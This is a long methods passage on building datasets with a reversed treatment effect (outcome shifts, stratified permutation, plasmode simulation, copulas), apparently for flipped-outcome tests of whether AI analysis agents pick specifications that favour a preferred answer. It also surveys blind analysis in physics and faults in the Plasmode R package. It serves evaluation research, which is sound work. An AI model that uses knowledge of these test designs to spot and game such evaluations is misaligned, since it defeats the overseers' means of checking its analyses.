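A shift exactly reverses the estimate from only one specification, whereas a label swap reverses the estimates from nearly all of them. In any linear regression that includes the treatment, adding 12 points to every treated patient's outcome adds 12 to the estimated effect. Suppose the unadjusted estimate is −6.0 and adjusting for body weight, which differs slightly between the arms by chance, changes it to −5.6. After the shift, the estimates are +6.0 and +6.4, so adjustment now strengthens the finding instead of weakening it. An exact reversal would have made the adjusted estimate +5.6, and in a randomized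 trial the discrepancy is usually this small.

Shifting the outcomes in observational data leaves the confounding in place, so the crude difference can change greatly in size as well as sign. Suppose doctors give the drug to sicker people, which adds 4 points to the crude difference, making it −2 when the adjusted difference is −6. A 12-point shift turns these into +10 and +6. The result is realistic, since sicker people still get the drug, but it gives an agent better grounds for doubting the reversed finding. Any confounding of this kind that the adjustment missed would exaggerate the harm in the reversed version, whereas it would hide part of the benefit in the original. An experimenter who uses observational data should look for a study with little confounding, or count objections about confounding separately from other objections.

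### Effects that differ between patients

A uniform shift assumes a constant effect. If the drug lowers pressure by 8 points in older patients and 4 in younger ones, adding 12 points to every treated patient gets the age pattern backwards, as a uniform change did for admissions. The experimenter can fix this by estimating the effect δ(x) for patients with covariates x and using

Y′ = Y − 2δ(x)T.

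Older treated patients then gain 16 points and younger ones 8, so the effects become +8 and +4.

To keep the mean of each age group unchanged as well, the experimenter replaces T with T − e(x), where e(x) is the propensity score. This can shift outcomes in a small group by a large amount. If 90% of older patients take the drug, those treated gain only 1.6 points, while the few controls lose 14.4.

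The model for δ(x) should include every covariate, such as sex, that an agent is likely to use for subgroup analysis. Noise in the subgroup estimates does little damage, because each subgroup's new estimate is the old one with its sign reversed. But a very flexible model starts to fit individual patients, and the shift then distorts their residuals.

A constant effect is almost impossible with a yes/no outcome because, as Wilson points out, every untreated person would need to have the same outcome under treatment. If the drug changed each patient's outcome by −1, everyone would go into hospital without it and nobody would with it. Wilson instead uses the *attributable effect*, introduced by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which is the number of events the treatment caused among the treated minus the number it prevented.

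In the trial, 40 of the 500 older treated patients went into hospital. At the controls' risk of 13%, 65 would have gone, so the estimated attributable effect is −25. *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017) explains that dividing this number by the number of treated patients gives the effect on the treated, which here is −5 percentage points. To reverse the effect, the experimenter needs an attributable effect of +25. The 25 patients the drug kept out of hospital cannot be identified from the data, so the experimenter has some freedom in choosing whose outcomes to change.

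### Permuting outcomes within strata

Shuffling the admissions column at random removes the effect rather than reversing it. The shuffle assigns the 160 admissions to the 2,000 patients regardless of arm, so each arm gets 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. Only about one shuffle in 1,500 would put 100 or more in the treated arm. Shuffling separately within *strata*, groups of patients with similar covariates, preserves the higher risk of older patients but still gives each arm about 80.

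Elsewhere, the purpose of such shuffling is to produce a null effect. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends it to researchers who want to try out planned analyses without seeing their findings. The shuffle hides the associations between variables but keeps each variable's distribution and the amount of missing data.

A reversal needs target counts as well:

1. Divide the patients into strata.
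2. Set a target number of events for each arm of each stratum.
3. Where an arm has too few events, choose patients without one and give them an event. Where it has too many, choose patients with an event and remove it.

| Stratum | Treated events | Control events | New treated events | New control events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 (500 treated, 500 controls) | 20 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| 65 and over (500 treated, 500 controls) | 40 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
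| Unequal arms (100 treated, 300 controls) | 6 | 30 | 12 | 24 |

When the arms of a stratum are the same size, the experimenter can swap their admission counts. In the stratum aged 65 and over, 25 treated patients gain an admission and 25 controls lose one. The younger stratum needs 15 changes in each arm. In total, only 80 of the 2,000 patients change outcome, and the number of admissions stays at 160.

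The last row of the table shows a separate example in which exchanging counts would be a mistake. The risks are 6% in treated patients and 10% in controls, but 30 events among 100 treated patients and 6 among 300 controls would make them 30% and 2%. To keep the total number of events K and reach a risk difference of d, a stratum with n₁ treated patients and n₀ controls needs

n₁(K + n₀d) / (n₁ + n₀)

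events in the treated arm. Here that is 100 × (36 + 300 × 0.04) / 400 = 12, which leaves 24 for the controls. The new risks are 12% and 8%. Exchanging the risks rather than the counts would also give a difference of +4 points, with 10 and 18 events, but the total would fall from 36 to 28.

### Choosing which rows to change

Strata based on age preserve the link between age and admission, but patients in a stratum differ in other ways. Suppose 100 of the 500 older treated patients have diabetes and account for 16 of the 40 admissions. Their risk is 16%, compared with 6% for the other 400, a ratio of 2.7. The experimenter has to add 25 admissions to this stratum. If they are picked at random from the 460 patients who were not admitted, about 5 will have diabetes and 20 will not. The risks become 21% and 11%, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

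Picking 10 patients with diabetes and 15 without gives risks of 26% and 9.75%, which keeps the ratio at 2.7. To get close to this split for many covariates at once, the experimenter can fit a model of admission and select patients with probability proportional to their predicted odds. The model should include final blood pressure, so that the extra admissions go mainly to patients with high readings. Removing events is easier, because a random 25 of the 65 older controls who were admitted will, on average, contain the right share of patients with diabetes.

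Taking only the patients with the highest predicted risk would exaggerate the role of risk. All 25 would have diabetes, and 41% of patients with diabetes would be in hospital, compared with 6% of the rest. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes an earlier method that resampled the highest-risk subjects and added them to the treated group. This has the same problem and can also leave duplicate rows. Bernauer and colleagues' scheme only removes events, because duplicates are easy to detect.

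*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) created known effects to test its comparison of depression treatments in insurance records. It began with 52 outcomes that none of the treatments should cause, such as ingrown nails, and added simulated cases to one treatment group until that group's true rate was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. It added the cases at random according to the risk predicted by a fitted model, which preserved the measured confounding. A reversal that keeps the total number of cases fixed also has to remove cases from the other group, which this method does not do.

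More recently, *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* created known effects by shifting the statistical estimate without changing the rows. This is enough for testing estimators but not agents.

An admission usually fills several columns, including a date, a length of stay and a cost. The experimenter can keep these consistent by pairing each treated patient who gains an admission with a control from the same stratum who loses one, and swapping all their outcome columns. Dates should be swapped as days since enrolment, or some patients will have admissions dated before they enrolled.

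### Sparse strata and clustered data

Very detailed strata contain too few events. Dividing the trial's patients by age group, sex, diabetes, smoking and ten hospitals gives 160 strata for 160 admissions, so most strata have a fractional target. Rounding each target to the nearest whole number can move the total effect far from its intended value. The experimenter can instead round up or down at random and then correct the totals, or replace the detailed strata with five or ten bands of predicted risk.

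Schuemie and colleagues added no cases to a treatment group in which fewer than 25 people had the outcome, because rounding would distort the true effect. They fitted no risk model when there were fewer than 100 cases overall, because the model would probably drop every covariate. The invented trial as a whole meets both minimums, but its younger treated patients had 20 admissions, which is below the minimum of 25.

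When data are clustered, each group's rows have to stay together. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, and moving admissions freely between hospitals makes the hospitals look more alike. Standard errors that allow for clustering then shrink, and the reversed result looks stronger than the original. If each hospital has patients in both arms, using hospitals as strata prevents this. If the trial assigned entire hospitals to the drug or to control, outcomes can't be exchanged between arms within a hospital, so the experimenter has to swap the labels of similar hospitals. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used whole groups in this way to create a null effect, reshuffling country-level immigration measures across about 107 combinations of country and survey wave.

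Repeated measurements on one patient form a cluster too. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 2, 4 and 6 points at three successive visits, the shifts should be 4, 8 and 12. A shift of 12 at every visit would make the harm shrink from one visit to the next.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have long altered their own data and results in similar ways, for fear that they would stop looking for errors once an answer matched their expectations. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked his machinist to choose the angle and measured it accurately only after completing the analysis.

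KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, used a formula:

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C.

The analysis program chose the sign and the constant C at random and displayed only the hidden value. Analysts could see how far a change in method moved the result, but not in which direction. They uncovered the true value one week before announcing it.

BaBar, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, had a further problem, because its analysts could read the rough answer off a graph. The experiment looked for a difference between B mesons and their antimatter counterparts. For each event it recorded a time difference Δt between two decays, which could be positive or negative. A real asymmetry would make the distribution of Δt lopsided in one direction for B mesons and in the other for their counterparts. BaBar hid the numerical answer with KTeV's formula and plotted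 the data on an altered scale:

blind Δt = (1 or −1) × s × Δt + offset,

where s is 1 for B mesons and −1 for their counterparts. Multiplying by s turns one distribution around so that it lies almost on top of the other. The hidden offset conceals the position of zero, without which nobody can tell how lopsided the distributions are.

The designers hid as little as they could. Analysts could check the blinded distributions for problems. They could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because a smooth curve would have shown the asymmetry, but they could plot the residuals, the gaps between data and curve. BaBar's *A Study of Time-Dependent CP-Violating Asymmetries and Flavor Oscillations* adds that the statistical errors stayed visible. Analysts could also check how well the experiment identified each particle and located its decay. They froze the analysis before revealing the answer.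 *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) reports that colleagues often reviewed a result while it was still hidden.

With a minus sign and C = 0, KTeV's formula simply reverses the reported result, which hides the original only from analysts who have agreed not to look at it. Golub (2023), a critic of blind analysis, notes in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that even with such analysts, KTeV had to remove the sign change early to evaluate its systematic errors fully. Reversed data raise a related difficulty, because a bias with a known direction, such as sicker people getting the drug, need not change sign when the effect does.

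Cosmologists have moved the alteration closer to the raw data. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, developed a method for the Dark Energy Survey, which measures the positions and shapes of galaxies. To each measured statistic d they add the difference between two theoretical predictions:

blinded d = d + prediction(reference universe + shift) − prediction(reference universe).

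This is an outcome shift applied to summary statistics. It keeps the real noise and any inconsistencies that would reveal a mistake. If the predictions depend linearly on the shifted quantities and the noise stays the same, nobody can distinguish the blinded data from data gathered in a different universe. Muir and colleagues also tried multiplying the statistics instead of adding to them, but this rescaled the noise as well as the signal. According to *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), the survey later used the additive method as one of three layers of blinding, along with randomly rescaling the galaxy shapes in the catalogue and hiding the axes on the final plots.

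The closest parallel to a reversed dataset comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps tens of millions of galaxies. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (Andrade, Mena-Fernández et al., 2024) describes how the project changed each galaxy's redshift, which astronomers use to calculate its distance. One part of the change is the same for all galaxies at a given redshift, like a uniform outcome shift. Another part depends on how densely galaxies cluster nearby, much as δ(x) depends on a patient's covariates. The changes are not random, because the altered catalogue has to fit some physically possible universe.

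The project left each galaxy's sky position unchanged because an earlier catalogue already listed it. An experimenter who reverses a published study should likewise leave unchanged any column that an agent could check against a public source.

Hiding the outcomes from agents may not be enough to prevent the kind of bias that a flipped-outcome test measures. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2021) shows that analysts who know which covariates predict the outcome can guess which adjustments will favour their preferred answer. In Fisher's model, once the sample is large, analysts who can't see the outcomes rank the possible adjustments in nearly the same order as analysts who can.

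This also affects the choice between swapping labels and shifting outcomes. Suppose the treated patients in a trial are slightly older than the controls, so adjusting for age makes the drug look better. An agent that favours the drug will adjust. After an outcome shift, the treated patients are still older, so the agent adjusts again, and an experimenter comparing its choices sees no difference. After a label swap, the treated patients are younger, and adjusting makes the drug look worse. If the agent now leaves age out, the experimenter can see the bias by comparing its choices.

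## Simulating new outcomes on real covariates

Swaps, shifts and permutations reuse patients' real outcomes. An experimenter can instead replace the outcomes with values simulated from a model, while keeping the real ages, diagnoses and test results. Statisticians call this *plasmode simulation*. It takes more modelling than a label swap, but the experimenter can aim for any effect, and the same code can produce both the reversed dataset and the regenerated original.

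The word "plasmode" dates from 1967, when Cattell and Jaspers used it for a set of numbers known to fit a mathematical model, according to *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023). Biologists later made plasmodes in the laboratory, for example by adding a known amount of a gene transcript to real samples. The popular statistical version comes from *Plasmode simulation for the evaluation of pharmacoepidemiologic methods in complex healthcare databases* (Franklin, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2014). Franklin's team wanted to compare ways of adjusting for confounding in insurance claims, and thought that ordinary simulated data missed important features of such records. They resampled patients from a real study of high- and low-intensity statin use, left the covariates and treatments unchanged, and simulated only the cardiovascular outcomes, using a treatment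 effect they chose. The simulated datasets closely resembled the real one and had a known treatment effect.

To reverse a study, an experimenter can follow much the same recipe:

1. Keep the patients' covariates, and for now their treatments too.
2. Fit a model of the outcome to the original data.
3. Replace the treatment coefficient with the reversed target.
4. Recalibrate the intercept so that the overall outcome rate stays believable.
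5. Draw a new outcome for each patient.

Franklin and colleagues resampled because they needed many datasets, but someone who needs a single file should use each patient exactly once. Drawing 2,000 patients with replacement from the invented trial would produce a file with only about 1,264 different people. The other 736 rows would repeat someone's age, weight and test results, and an agent can find those repeats with one command.

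### One patient's new outcome

For a yes/no outcome the usual choice is a logistic model,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·drug + c·older,

where p is the patient's probability of admission, and *drug* and *older* (65 and over) are each 1 or 0. Fitting it to the invented trial gives a = −2.60, b = −0.56 and c = 0.70. The table follows one treated patient, aged 70, through steps 3 and 4.

| | Intercept | Drug coefficient | Patient's log-odds | Patient's risk | Expected admissions in the trial |
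|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | −2.60 | −0.56 | −2.46 | 8% | 160 |
| Coefficient reversed | −2.60 | +0.56 | −1.34 | 21% | 262 |
| Intercept recalibrated as well | −3.16 | +0.56 | −1.90 | 13% | 160 |

In step 5, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and records an admission if the number is below 0.13. This patient's number is 0.41, so the program records no admission.

The last row of the table reproduces the version with exchanged arms, in which 6% of controls and 10% of treated patients need admission. Those are expected values, and a single draw typically misses them by about 7 admissions among controls and 9 among treated patients. Each draw takes a fraction of a second, so the experimenter can repeat it until the counts are exactly 60 and 100, which takes about 440 draws on average.

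Fresh draws discard all the real admissions, but the experimenter can keep most of them. If a patient's risk rises from p to q, the experimenter keeps any existing admission and otherwise adds one with probability (q − p)/(1 − p), which is 5.6% for older treated patients. If the risk falls from p to q, the experimenter keeps each existing admission with probability q/p, which is 61% for older controls. Only about 80 patients change outcome, as with the permutation in the previous section, and columns that the model ignores keep much of their relation to admission. However, this rule leaves the original file untouched because its risks do not change, so artifacts could reveal which file was altered. Drawing fresh outcomes for both files avoids this.

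### Calibrating the intercept

In the trial, the new intercept is the old intercept plus the old drug coefficient, because the arms have equal numbers of young and old patients. Most datasets lack this balance, and a logistic model has no general formula for the intercept that produces a given outcome rate.

Austin (2023), in *The iterative bisection procedure*, finds the intercept that gives a target outcome rate by repeated halving. The search starts with a range that must contain the intercept, such as −10 to 10, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. In an example with ten covariates and a target rate of 10%, an intercept of 0 gave 73%, −5 gave 6% and −2.5 gave 31%. On the fourteenth try, −4.369 gave 9.99%. Austin simulated outcomes for a million people at each try. Averaging the predicted probabilities over the patients in the file is quicker and adds no random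 error.

The same search can find the drug coefficient. If the methods section fixes the control risk at 10%, the experimenter wants the version with 149 admissions among the treated. The intercept then stays at −2.60, and only the drug coefficient varies. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 15.4% admissions in the treated arm, 0.25 gives 12.5%, and 0.375 gives 13.9%. The search ends at 0.46.

Borrowing a coefficient from another study instead is risky. In simstudy's *Targeted logistic model coefficients*, a guide to an R package for simulating data, a log odds ratio of −0.40 produces a risk ratio of 0.82 in one population and 0.93 in another, where the covariates are distributed differently and affect the outcome more strongly.

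*Statistical thinking in simulation design* (2023) derives an exact formula for the intercept in models on the log scale, whose coefficients are log risk ratios. The intercept multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, so the experimenter divides the target rate by the average risk at an intercept of zero and takes the logarithm. Unlike a logistic model, however, such a model can give some patients a probability above 1.

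### Noise for continuous outcomes

For blood pressure, the model is linear:

final pressure = a + b·drug + c·older + residual.

The residual is the part of a reading that the model does not explain. Suppose the fitted equation is 142 − 6·drug + 4·older. The treated 70-year-old has a predicted pressure of 140 and a real reading of 151, so the residual is +11. Reversing the drug coefficient and keeping the overall mean at 141 gives 136 + 6·drug + 4·older, which predicts 146 for this patient. There are three ways to get from the prediction to a reading:

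- Add back the patient's own residual, which gives 157. This is the centred shift from the previous section.
- Add another patient's residual, chosen at random. If it is −8, the new reading is 138.
- Add a random number from a normal distribution with the standard deviation of the residuals, here 14.9.

Normal noise is the easiest to program and the least realistic. It removes outliers and skewness and puts decimals on readings that nurses recorded as whole numbers. It can also make some hospital costs negative, if cost is the outcome.

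*REFINE2* (Meng and Huang, 2021) resamples residuals with replacement, using data on 1,178 participants in a Singapore birth cohort to estimate how a mother's obesity before pregnancy affects her child's weight. Resampling preserves the overall distribution of the residuals, but not which participants have large ones. If readings vary by 20 points among older patients and 8 among younger ones, mixing the residuals gives everyone a spread of about 15. Drawing each residual from someone in the same arm and age group avoids this. If the file has two related outcomes, such as upper and lower blood pressure, both residuals should come from the same person, or the two readings will no longer rise and fall together.

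Resampling still breaks the link between the outcome and any column missing from the model. If the model omits kidney disease, for example, a patient whose blood pressure was high because of it gets another patient's residual. For a continuous outcome, a shift is usually better than a simulation because it keeps each patient's own residual. Resampling is worth this drawback when the experimenter needs several versions of the file, or a regenerated original that differs from the real one.

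The choice of noise also leaves room for coding errors. The code published by Franklin, Abdia and Wang in *Performs the plasmode simulation* uses normal noise for continuous outcomes, but it passes the residual variance to an R function that expects the standard deviation. With the trial's blood pressures, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 221 instead of 14.9, and roughly a quarter of the patients would have negative blood pressure. The code also has a default treatment effect of 1, which its documentation calls an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, but in a linear model the code adds one unit to every treated patient's outcome.

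### What a simple model leaves out

The new outcomes contain only the relations that the experimenter put in the model. Suppose a fifth of the patients have diabetes, and the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in them and by 5 in everyone else, for an average of 6. An agent that tests for this difference in the original data will find it, with a z of about 3. But if the model has a single drug coefficient, its estimate is −6 for all patients. When the experimenter flips the sign and draws new outcomes, the drug raises blood pressure by 6 points in both groups, and the difference between them is lost.

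Curved relations disappear in the same way. If very thin and very heavy patients both often need admission, a straight-line term for weight may come out near zero, and the simulated admissions will then barely depend on weight. Schreck and colleagues warn that the choice of model can create associations as well as remove real ones. They also point out that if the coefficients are estimated with a sparse method, which sets many of them to zero, any later analysis will favour sparse methods.

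Karim (2026) points out in *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* that when methods are compared on simulated data, an analysis whose model has the same form as the generating model is correct by construction. In Karim's simulations on hospital data, a simple regression method had the smallest error when its model matched the generator, but did worse than more flexible methods once the generator contained structure that the regression lacked. In a flipped-outcome test, an agent that runs a plain logistic regression on data generated by a model of the same form will therefore look more competent than it would on real data, and an agent that looks for complications will find none. This is another reason to compare the reversed dataset with a regenerated original.

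An experimenter can add the missing terms to the model, but must then reverse every term that involves the treatment. In the diabetes example, the drug coefficient is −5 and the extra effect in people with diabetes is another −5. Changing only the first to +5 gives an effect of +5 in patients without diabetes, zero in those with it, and +4 on average. In a more extreme case, Meng and Huang set the treatment coefficient to 6.6 kilograms but kept the interaction terms and made them five times larger, and the true average effect was 1.193.

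Shaw and colleagues recommend flexible models or machine learning to generate the data. These models often have no treatment coefficient to reverse. The experimenter can predict each patient's risk with and without the drug, then swap the predictions, so that treated patients get their predicted risk without the drug and controls get their predicted risk with it. This reverses both the average effect and all its variation between patients. Each patient's predictions should come from a model fitted to other patients, because a flexible model can otherwise memorize who was hospitalized.

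When the file has several outcomes, the experimenter has to simulate them in causal order, starting with final blood pressure and then drawing admissions from a model that includes the new pressure. The drug coefficient in that second model covers only the effects that don't go through blood pressure. In the earlier causal chain, those effects account for only 1 of the 4 extra admissions per hundred. Someone who sets the drug term to the full 4 will count the other 3 twice and produce 7 extra admissions per hundred.

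### Keeping or redrawing the treatment

Franklin and colleagues kept each patient's original treatment, a design that Shaw and colleagues call Sample Treatment. In the alternative, Generate Treatment, the experimenter keeps only the covariates and redraws the treatment from a fitted propensity score. Shaw and colleagues argue that only Generate Treatment fairly tests methods that rely on propensity scores.

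Those methods assume *positivity*, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. Suppose the original file has only one 71-year-old woman with diabetes and a starting pressure of 163, and she took the drug. Every copy of her in the simulation also took the drug, so her probability of treatment in the simulated population is 1, although her doctor might well have decided otherwise.

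A propensity model pools her with similar patients and may estimate a probability of 0.6. *Inverse probability weighting*, a common adjustment method, then gives her a weight of 1/0.6 = 1.67, so that she also represents similar patients who went without the drug. That weight is right only if she goes untreated 40% of the time. When the method estimates the average outcome under treatment, its error is the average over all patients of

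((T − e) / e) × expected outcome under treatment,

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and e is the propensity score. The multiplier is +0.67 for this woman and −1 for a similar patient who was untreated. Over many fresh samples from a real population, the positive and negative terms cancel. In one fixed set of patients they leave a remainder, and every simulated dataset inherits it. The remainder shrinks as the number of patients grows, but only as fast as the standard error does, so it never becomes negligible.

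Shaw and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets for each scenario. The table shows the average bias in the estimated treatment effect as a percentage of the true effect.

| Scenario | Method | Treatment kept | Treatment redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous outcome, 1,000 patients | Weighting | −7.3% | 0.2% |
| | Matching | −18.0% | 0.9% |
| | Correct outcome regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare outcome, 10,000 patients | Weighting | 9.4% | −0.1% |
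| | Matching | 8.5% | −0.1% |
| | Correct outcome regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Health records, 5% outcome rate, 10,000 patients | Weighting | 1.2% | −0.2% |
| | Matching | 0.4% | −0.2% |
| | Correct outcome regression | −0.2% | −0.2% |

Keeping the treatments made sound methods look biased in the artificial scenarios. Even the unadjusted comparison in a randomized trial showed more bias than it should have. The problem was much smaller in the last scenario, which used records of people starting antidepressants or psychotherapy. There, 95% confidence intervals for weighting and matching contained the true value about 95% of the time under both designs.

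Karim shows that the problem depends on how detailed the covariates are. Among 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom received a heart catheter, the lowest treatment probability was 0.18 when Karim sorted them into coarse groups. It was zero with the full covariates, because almost every patient then had a unique combination of values. In Karim's simulations, weighting with a simple propensity model was barely affected, and the methods that failed used machine learning. So it isn't settled which analyses the problem affects most in practice.

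### Does the warning apply to a single dataset?

Most of this problem does not apply to a reversed dataset that includes each patient once. The bias arises because the same patients appear with the same treatments in thousands of datasets, so a chance imbalance between the arms never averages out. In a single dataset, that imbalance is due to chance, as in any real study. Doctors or a coin flip assigned the treatments with real probabilities. An agent that fits a propensity model to the reversed dataset will get the same scores as in the original and can use them just as well.

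The warning does apply when an experimenter uses simulation to find out which analyses recover the reversed effect, for example by generating 1,000 versions of the file and running each analysis on all of them. If every version keeps the real treatments, matching and weighting could look wrong, and the experimenter might remove them from the list of sound specifications. An agent that later used one of them would lose marks for a sensible choice. Redrawing the treatment in these test runs prevents that, even if the final file keeps the real treatments.

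The warning also matters a little if the experimenter gives agents many files built from the same patients. Suppose the treated patients happen to be slightly older, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the crude risk difference. The regenerated originals will then average −3.8 and the reversed datasets +4.2, and generating more files won't remove this shift. Adjusting for age removes most of it.

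Redrawing the treatment also has drawbacks. As with a label swap, the experimenter has to rebuild columns such as pill counts. The trial has exactly 1,000 patients in each arm. Shuffling the existing labels keeps those numbers, while independent coin flips would give 1,000 plus or minus about 22. In observational data, the new treatments reflect only what the propensity model includes. Karim also recommends limiting the propensity score, for example to between 0.05 and 0.95, although the fitted scores in the catheter data went as low as 0.003. Such limits are reasonable for testing methods, but they remove the hard-to-compare patients whom a careful agent ought to notice. For a single reversed dataset, keeping the real treatments is usually simpler and more realistic.

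### Four faults in Plasmode 0.1.0

Redrawing the treatment also creates more opportunities for software errors. The R package Plasmode 0.1.0, from 2017, includes the code with the noise error. The main archive of R packages withdrew it in 2021, but researchers have continued to use it in published work. In *When bad adjustment looks good*, Karim (2026) examined the package's function for yes/no outcomes in the setting that should redraw the treatment and then simulate the outcome. Karim found four faults, none of which triggers an error message.

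The first fault is that the function sorts one copy of the data by treatment, leaves another in its original order, and then uses the same row numbers for both. Patients therefore get a treatment probability calculated from somebody else's covariates. In an artificial cohort of 4,000 people, only one person got the probability calculated from their own covariates.

Karim measured the fault's effect by applying the original propensity model to the new treatments and calculating the *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a random treated patient above a random untreated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.503 with the fault and 0.841 after Karim corrected it, close to the 0.837 in the original cohort. In the catheter data, the AUC rose from 0.496 to 0.757.

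The fault had almost erased the confounding. The true effect in these runs was zero, and a crude comparison was off by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 30.4 after the correction. Karim then tried four adjusted analyses, two of which deliberately left out half the covariates. On the corrected data, the two incomplete analyses were off by 10 to 11 points, while the other two were off by less than 1. On the faulty data, all four looked about equally accurate. In a flipped-outcome test, this would let a careless agent get the same answer as a careful one.

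The damage depends on how the user sorted the file. When Karim sorted the patients by propensity score, 97% still received someone else's probability. But it was so similar to their own that most of the confounding remained. Sorting treated patients first reversed the direction of the confounding.

The second fault is worse for a reversal. The function simulates outcomes from each patient's original treatment but returns the newly drawn treatment. Karim set an odds ratio of 2 (a coefficient of 0.693) and fitted a model with both treatment columns. The coefficient was 0.696 for the original column and 0.017 for the returned column. If this happened in the invented trial, the reversed file would show admission rates of about 8% in both arms, while the manuscript reported harm.

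Third, the package omits the calibrated intercept when it calculates the true effect. It reported a risk difference of 11.1 percentage points when the model implied 8.5. Even the 8.5 figure applies to the original treatment column, not the one the package returns.

The fourth fault makes the package miss the rates the user requests. Karim asked for 30% of patients to be treated and got 24.1%. The outcome rate, also set at 30%, came out at 24.2% with no treatment effect and 22.4% with an odds ratio of 2. The package calibrates its intercepts on the full source cohort, where 50.6% of people were treated, and then samples treated and untreated people in different proportions. Before Karim corrected the rows, the share treated was exactly 30%, so the first fault had hidden part of the fourth.

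Karim sums up a sound generator in three correspondences, each with a check:

| Correspondence | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Each patient's treatment probability comes from that patient's own covariates | Apply the original propensity model to the new file and look for a large drop in AUC |
| Intervention | The outcome comes from the treatment column in the returned file | Fit an outcome model with both the original and the returned treatment, and see which one carries the effect |
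| Target | The reported effect follows from the model that produced the outcomes | Recalculate it from that model's coefficients and calibrated intercept |

Comparing the requested rates with the achieved ones is a separate check, because a generator can pass the other three checks and still miss the requested rates. Karim also suggests shuffling the input rows and running the generator again. The individual draws will differ, but the AUC, the rates and the estimated bias should stay about the same.

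The AUC check doesn't work in a randomized trial, because covariates don't predict treatment and the AUC is about 0.5 even when the rows are matched correctly. The experimenter can refit the outcome model instead. In the invented trial, the age coefficient in the new file should be near 0.70, give or take about 0.17, and mismatched rows would pull it towards zero. If the experimenter keeps the real treatments, there is only one treatment column, so the second fault can't occur.

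Testing a generator by setting the effect to zero and confirming that the analysis finds no effect would miss two of the four faults. When the treatment has no effect, it makes no difference which treatment column produced the outcomes, and the true risk difference is zero with or without the intercept. The experimenter should therefore run all these checks on files with the original effect and files with the reversed effect. The same checks apply to other tools for this kind of simulation, such as the R package causl, which Evans demonstrates in *Plasmode Simulation*.

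## Generating the whole table with copulas and other models

Plasmode simulation keeps real patients' covariates, but an experimenter can't always use them. A hospital may forbid sending its records to the company that runs the agent. The agent may have been trained on the dataset and have memorized the published result. Or no dataset may exist, as with the invented trial, which is only a small table of summary figures. In these cases the experimenter has to generate every column. Otherwise real covariates are the better choice, because every generator loses some of the patterns in real data.

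A generated table can still reveal private information. According to *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026), practitioners long relied on the idea that "fake" records present no risk. They saw a need to measure the risk once larger models became prone to overfitting and replicating real records. Even a table with no copied rows can expose someone. *RAPID* (2026) points out that a faithful copy keeps the relations between columns, from which an outsider may infer a person's diagnosis or income. If a hospital won't share its records, the generated file should therefore need its approval too.

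### Ranks and copulas

A *copula* is a function that describes how variables depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each. It works on ranks, where a patient's rank on a variable is the share of patients with a value at or below theirs. Someone heavier than 90% of patients, for example, has a rank of 0.9 for weight. The ranks of any continuous variable, such as weight or cost, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so converting every column to ranks removes the differences between their distributions and leaves only the information about which ranks occur together.

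For two variables, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that a patient's rank is at most u on the first and at most v on the second. If the variables are independent, C(u, v) = uv, and 1% of patients are in the top tenth on both. A *Gaussian copula* takes its dependence from the normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, it raises that share to about 3.2%.

Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that this separation is always possible. Let F(x₁, …, x_d) be the probability that every variable is at or below the given value, and let F₁, …, F_d be the distributions of the single variables. Then there is a copula C such that

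F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

If all the variables are continuous, there is only one such copula. Conversely, any copula combined with any set of continuous distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An experimenter can therefore replace the distribution of the outcome without changing the copula.

To generate a table with a Gaussian copula, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Convert each column to ranks.
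2. Convert each rank to a *normal score*, the value with that rank in a standard normal distribution. A rank of 0.5 becomes 0, and a rank of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Calculate the correlations between the scores.
4. Draw new scores with the same correlations.
5. Convert each new score to a rank, and look up the value with that rank in the column's own distribution.

The Synthetic Data Vault software package pairs a Gaussian copula with estimated distributions in this way, according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026). For the last step, the experimenter can use the sorted values of the real column instead of a formula, as *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* (2026) does with student records. If there is no source dataset, the experimenter can start from step 4 with published means, standard deviations and correlations.

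### One patient in two files

Take a treated patient whose weight has a rank of 0.9, and suppose that weight and final blood pressure have a correlation of 0.5. The program draws a random number from a standard normal distribution to represent everything else that affects this patient's blood pressure. The draw is 0.2. The normal score for blood pressure is then

0.5 × 1.28 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.17 = 0.81.

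The square root keeps the standard deviation of the scores at 1. In the original trial, treated patients have a mean of 138 and a standard deviation of 15, so this patient's reading is 138 + 15 × 0.81, or about 150. In a reversed version where controls stay at 144 and treated patients average 150, the same score gives a reading of about 162.

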